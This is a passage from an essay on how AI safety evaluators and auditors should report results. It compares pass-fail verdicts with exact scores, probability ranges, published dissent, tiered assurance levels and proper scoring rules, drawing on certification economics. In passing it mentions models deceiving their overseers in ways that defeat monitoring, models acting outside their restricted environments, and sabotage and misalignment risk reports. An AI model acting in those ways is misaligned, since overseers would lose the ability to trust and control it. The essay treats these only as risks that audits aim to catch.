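A pass-fail verdict makes it easier to check whether a company followed its own policy. Once the company declares that a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator can look for the safeguards the policy requires. Whether the company made a "strong argument" for safety depends on who judges the argument. Mowshowitz wouldn't trust every developer to judge its own, but he recognises that a government with that job would have an arbitrary veto over releases. A fixed threshold gives both developers and governments less discretion.

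Exact numbers can inform the public better than simple grades, although many people assume the opposite. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, describe an example. American law requires large appliances to carry a label with their exact energy use and expected running cost. In 2005, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the figures with stars. The commission reviewed the evidence, ran its own tests and concluded that shoppers learned most from the exact expected cost. A verdict may still help the public more with AI than with appliances, because few people are as used to thinking about a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe as they are about dollars per year.

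Secrecy is a stronger reason to leave things out. Anthropic redacts text from its risk reports that could help people misuse a model, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Evaluators also have to keep some test questions private so that companies can't train models on them. These are good reasons to withhold methods, working attacks and training data, but seldom the conclusion. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from an estimate that the risk is between 0.5 and 2 per cent, but a list of refusal rates for each kind of attack would show them where to start.

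### What a certifier earns by revealing little

An evaluator may also keep its grades coarse because coarse grades are more profitable. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen explain that nearly every product passes, and that sellers pay a high fee because they fear their product will otherwise look like one of the few that failed.

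Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with all values equally likely, and only sellers know the value of their own products. If the certifier publishes exact values, it earns the most by charging a fee of 25. A seller whose product is worth 50 then keeps 25 after the fee, and would get the same without a certificate, because buyers assume uncertified products are worth between 0 and 50, or 25 on average. Only sellers above 50 apply, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market.

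Now suppose the certifier gives the same pass to every product worth more than 1. Buyers pay 50.5 for a product that passed and 0.5 for one without a certificate. The certifier can charge almost 50, and 99 per cent of sellers will pay. It earns about four times as much while telling buyers very little.

This result depends on sellers knowing the value of what they are selling and on the certifier selling a single certificate. In *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit*, Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel (2026) study sellers who don't yet know that value and can buy several pieces of evidence. In their example, a landowner can pay an engineer to test whether a plot is stable enough to build on. A stable plot is worth 1, an unstable one is worth nothing, and everyone believes the plot has a three-quarters chance of being stable. Buyers can't see whether the owner had the land tested.

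If buyers expect every owner to get a report, an owner without one gets nothing for the plot, and the engineer could charge up to 0.75 for a report. But if buyers expect no reports, an untested plot sells for 0.75. A good report would then raise the price by 0.25, and the owner has a three-quarters chance of getting one, so the report is worth only about 0.19. The engineer can't choose what buyers expect and so can be sure of earning at most about 0.19 from one report.

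The engineer can guarantee a higher income by selling two reports. Suppose the plot is stable if it has no sinkholes or if the soil is compact enough, and that each condition is true half the time. The engineer sells a report on each condition, at just under 0.125 apiece. Whatever buyers expect, an owner who hasn't bought both reports then gains by buying another. The engineer can be sure of earning almost 0.25, and the two reports together show whether the land is stable. Haghpanah and colleagues prove that, in general, certifiers can approach their highest guaranteed income only with tests that come ever closer to revealing the exact value.

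Monopoly alone therefore doesn't have to lead to coarse grades. Lizzeri's warning would matter most for AI if every developer needed a certificate from the same approved firm. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but Goel and Thakor found that it can make credit ratings coarser, so a regulator shouldn't rely on competition to produce detail.

Banning coarse grades could also backfire. Pollrich and Wagner study certifiers who might take bribes and find that coarse disclosure limits the bribes sellers can offer. They warn that a ban could make the market fail, especially where certifiers earn little from a good reputation.

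### When coarse grades bring in more companies

Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue for coarse grades even when the certifier wants only to inform the public. The certifier can't force anyone to take part, and a company with mediocre results may refuse if it expects an exact score.

Suppose the quality of AI companies' safety practices is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own quality and wants the public to think it is high. Being assessed takes staff time and exposes secrets, which a company considers as bad as a 40-point drop in the public's estimate of its quality.

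Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company counts the trouble of being assessed as a loss of 40 points. If the assessor publishes exact scores, a company at 80 ends up with 80 − 40 = 40. If it refuses, the public assumes its score is between 0 and 80, or 40 on average, so it is indifferent, and every company below 80 refuses. If the assessor instead publishes only a pass for companies above 50, the public assumes an average score of 75 for companies that pass and 25 for the others. The difference of 50 points is more than the 40 lost, so every company above 50 agrees to be assessed.

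Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honours" scheme, in which middling companies get a plain pass and the best get exact scores. The last column of the table is the square root of the average squared error in the public's estimates.

| What the assessor publishes | Companies that agree | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 29 |
| Exact scores | Best 20% | 21 |
| A pass above 50 | Best 50% | 14 |
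| A pass from 40 to 80, exact scores above 80 | Best 60% | 10 |

The pass-fail scheme discards the best companies' scores, but it separates the middling companies from the worst. That matters for safety because, under exact scoring, companies at 5 and 75 would both have refused and looked the same.

The result depends on how much companies dislike being assessed. If they disliked it as much as losing 10 points, instead of 40, the best 80 per cent of companies would take part under exact scores, and the typical error would be less than 3 points, compared with 14 for pass-fail. Pass-fail beats exact scores in this example only when the dislike is equivalent to more than about 31 points. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that if companies dislike assessment at all, the most informative scheme is either pass-fail or honours. But as that dislike approaches zero, the best scheme gives almost everyone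 an exact score.

Environmental labels fit this theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found data for 174 voluntary labels in rich countries, and only five of them had exact grades or more than a few levels. All five compulsory labels had fine or exact grades. Five compulsory labels is a small sample, and governments may differ from private certifiers in other ways, but the pattern is hard to explain if labels are coarse mainly because consumers can't understand numbers.

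### Whether the argument fits AI companies

In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler find that a less informative test can leave the market better informed if it draws in more sellers. This is relevant to AI companies because they can usually refuse an outside assessor. Few of KPMG's clients accepted published grades, as we would expect if more detailed results discourage participation.

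The burden of an audit on AI companies may not be heavy enough to justify pass-fail grades. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is trivial for a leading developer. Exposed secrets and delayed releases are probably larger burdens, and secure access arrangements can reduce the risk of exposure. Anthropic let METR publish a range for how fast the company was improving its models, so at least one company is willing to take part without the protection of a coarse grade.

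The argument also depends on the public noticing who refused. Refusals should be easy to notice among so few leading developers, but companies could leave METR's spring study without the public knowing. METR acknowledged that it hadn't designed this pilot to provide robust accountability.

AI companies, unlike the companies in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, often don't know how safe their models are until somebody tests them. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes a 1985 result by Matthews and Postlewaite about sellers in this position. If sellers may keep their test results private, they all get tested and disclose everything, because buyers would treat silence as a sign of a bad result. But if the law requires sellers to publish any result, nobody gets tested, because buyers then know that a silent seller isn't hiding a bad one. A government that requires AI companies to publish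 their results should therefore require the tests as well. Companies then can't refuse, so coarse grades are no longer needed to persuade them to be tested.

### Adding the margin, the probability and the confidence

A company can keep a binding verdict and print the evidence next to it. The simplest way is to give the best estimate, its range and its distance from the threshold. METR's October data on AI progress at Anthropic would be reported as "below the threshold of 2, best estimate 1.9, range 1.5 to 2.8". A regulator could still act on the verdict, and a reader with a different threshold could use the estimate and range.

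Ranges are still uncommon in AI research. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anthropic published a margin of error for its 2025 weapons-planning trial, and METR gave a range in November, but company verdicts rarely include one. An evaluator who fears being wrong can also make a range so wide that no outcome could contradict it.

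A company that uses words such as "very low" could add the probabilities it has in mind, for example "very low (less than 0.1 per cent a year)". As the experiments with climate reports showed, this reduces misreading but doesn't end it. Adding probabilities would also have shown how much the risk rose between February and April 2026, when Anthropic called it "very low" both times. But readers can't check a probability any more easily than a word, so an evaluator with a stake in the outcome can still choose a low one. Anthropic's main verdicts on misalignment and OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra didn't include probabilities.

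Anthropic rated misalignment risk "low" in August 2026 without showing how much of that rating came from doubt. Separate grades for risk and confidence would show this. Mowshowitz supports the rating and says he would have chosen it even if he had believed all of Anthropic's main claims. He is right that a release decision should account for doubt, but Anthropic could have published "very low if our argument holds, low once we allow for mistakes".

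Anthropic stated its uncertainty separately in its February grade for novel weapons, and METR (2026) did the same in its review of the section on automated research. However, a confidence grade gives evaluators a new way to protect themselves, because one who always reports low confidence can never look badly wrong. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest a different separation, with separate parts of a report for what a model can do, how well its safe behaviour holds up under pressure and what the company discloses, so that a good result in one part can't hide a bad one in another.

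### Publishing disagreement

An agreed verdict doesn't show whether everyone found the question easy or half the experts objected. Companies can keep this detail by publishing the objections with the verdict. In October 2025, Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) together with two reviews, one by METR and one by Anthropic employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger.

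The company still decides how much dissent to invite. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it hadn't done so by the time the report came out, although METR reviewed the section on automated research in November. Staff may also hesitate to disagree publicly with their employer. Collecting everyone's estimates anonymously before any discussion would make dissent easier and show whether one person in sixteen disagreed or seven.

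### A full report for the regulator

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish in any form. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of what the auditor examined, what it concluded and how far readers can rely on that conclusion. If the company writes the summary, the auditor would certify that it is fair, and an arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes about redactions.

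This protects secrets without leaving the company as the only judge of what matters. For example, a regulator could see that AI's effect on research speed was close to the threshold in a private report but listed only as below it in the public version. METR wrote both private reports and a public one in its spring study, but the private ones went to the companies, so no outside authority could compare them with the public version.

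Insurers, customers and researchers would still have only the summary and would have to trust the regulator, which might be short of experts or reluctant to embarrass a company its government depends on. A rule requiring the full report to be released after two or three years would let readers judge whether the summary had been fair, and by then most of the commercial secrets would be out of date.

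### How far an audit can be relied on

Two evaluators may both report finding no serious problem, even though one spent three weeks testing a model from outside the company and the other spent a year inside it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, whatever its conclusion, so an auditor could reach the third level and conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

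| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system from outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
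| 3, high | Several years | Everything, with constant monitoring | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million a year |

An audit's level of assurance can greatly change what a clean result means, so a reader who sees only the word "clean" can't tell how likely a hidden problem still is. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies have a serious hidden problem, that a limited audit finds 30 per cent of these and a high-assurance audit finds 90 per cent, and that neither raises false alarms. After a clean limited audit, the chance of a hidden problem is still 0.07/0.97, or about 7 per cent. After a clean high-assurance audit, it is about 1 per cent.

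The levels also address errors that a finer risk scale would not fix. An audit can be right about a company's main product but still mislead readers about the company if a more powerful internal model has fewer safeguards. A conclusion can also go out of date within days if the company changes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when any condition fails. That might have exposed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor conversations long before eleven months had passed.

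In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be practical by mid-2026 and the two highest possibly in 2027. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic resembles the second level in its length, interviews and use of internal data, although it examined the speed of progress rather than the company's safety practices.

With these levels, companies would still have a reason to buy the cheapest audit that satisfies their customers, and to advertise "Level 2" as if it meant a model was safe. Auditors would also still want the next contract. Brundage and colleagues say that fees shouldn't depend on the result, but admit that this isn't enough if an auditor expects future work to depend on it. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

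### Rewarding honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule gives an evaluator a direct reason to report the probability she really believes, which none of these formats does. It scores forecasts against outcomes in such a way that forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. Friedman and colleagues used one such rule, the Brier score, to judge political forecasts.

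Suppose that an evaluator believes there is a 30 per cent chance that outside testers will break a safeguard within three months. Her contract deducts $100,000 times the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the testers succeed and 0 if they don't. If her true belief is $p$ and she reports $r$, she expects to lose $100,000 times

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=p(1-p)+(r-p)^2.$$

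The first part doesn't depend on what she reports, and the second is zero only if she reports her true belief. She expects to lose $21,000 if she reports 30 per cent, and $25,000 if she reports 10 or 50 per cent.

If the contract deducted $100,000 times the absolute difference instead of its square, she would no longer have an incentive to forecast honestly. An honest forecast of 30 per cent would cost her $42,000 on average and a forecast of 0 only $30,000, so she would do best to say that the safeguard will certainly hold. A badly designed reward can be enough to make a forecaster report a graded belief as a pass-fail verdict.

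Even under a proper rule, the evaluator's other interests can distort her report. If every percentage point of reported risk costs her $200 in future business, she does best to report 20 per cent when she believes the risk is 30 per cent. Raising the deduction to $1 million times the squared difference would reduce the understatement to one percentage point.

Even the larger deduction isn't enough for very small probabilities. Suppose she believes the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 2 per cent but reports 0.1 per cent. Under the original contract, the false report costs her $36 on average ($100,000 × 0.019²), while she gains $380 in future business. The larger deduction would raise her average loss to $361, still less than her gain. Other scoring rules penalize confident mistakes more heavily, but most of the penalty comes after a catastrophe, when there may be nobody left to collect it.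 Since catastrophes are so rare, it could also take a century or more to tell an accurate forecaster from a lucky one.

Scoring rules therefore work best for events that are fairly likely and whose outcomes someone other than the evaluator can confirm within months. Evaluators could forecast whether outside testers will break a safeguard, whether the next model will pass a particular test, or how many times a company's models will act outside their restricted environments. After fifty or a hundred such forecasts, readers would have some idea of how much to trust an evaluator's numbers.

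They would still have to take the final steps of the argument on trust. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that someone breaks a safeguard at 20 per cent, the chance that an attacker then uses the model at 5 per cent, and the chance that the attack causes a catastrophe at 1 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.01 per cent. A good record of forecasting whether safeguards will be broken supports only the first figure. If the last figure should be 10 per cent, the true risk is ten times as high, and her scored forecasts would not reveal the mistake.
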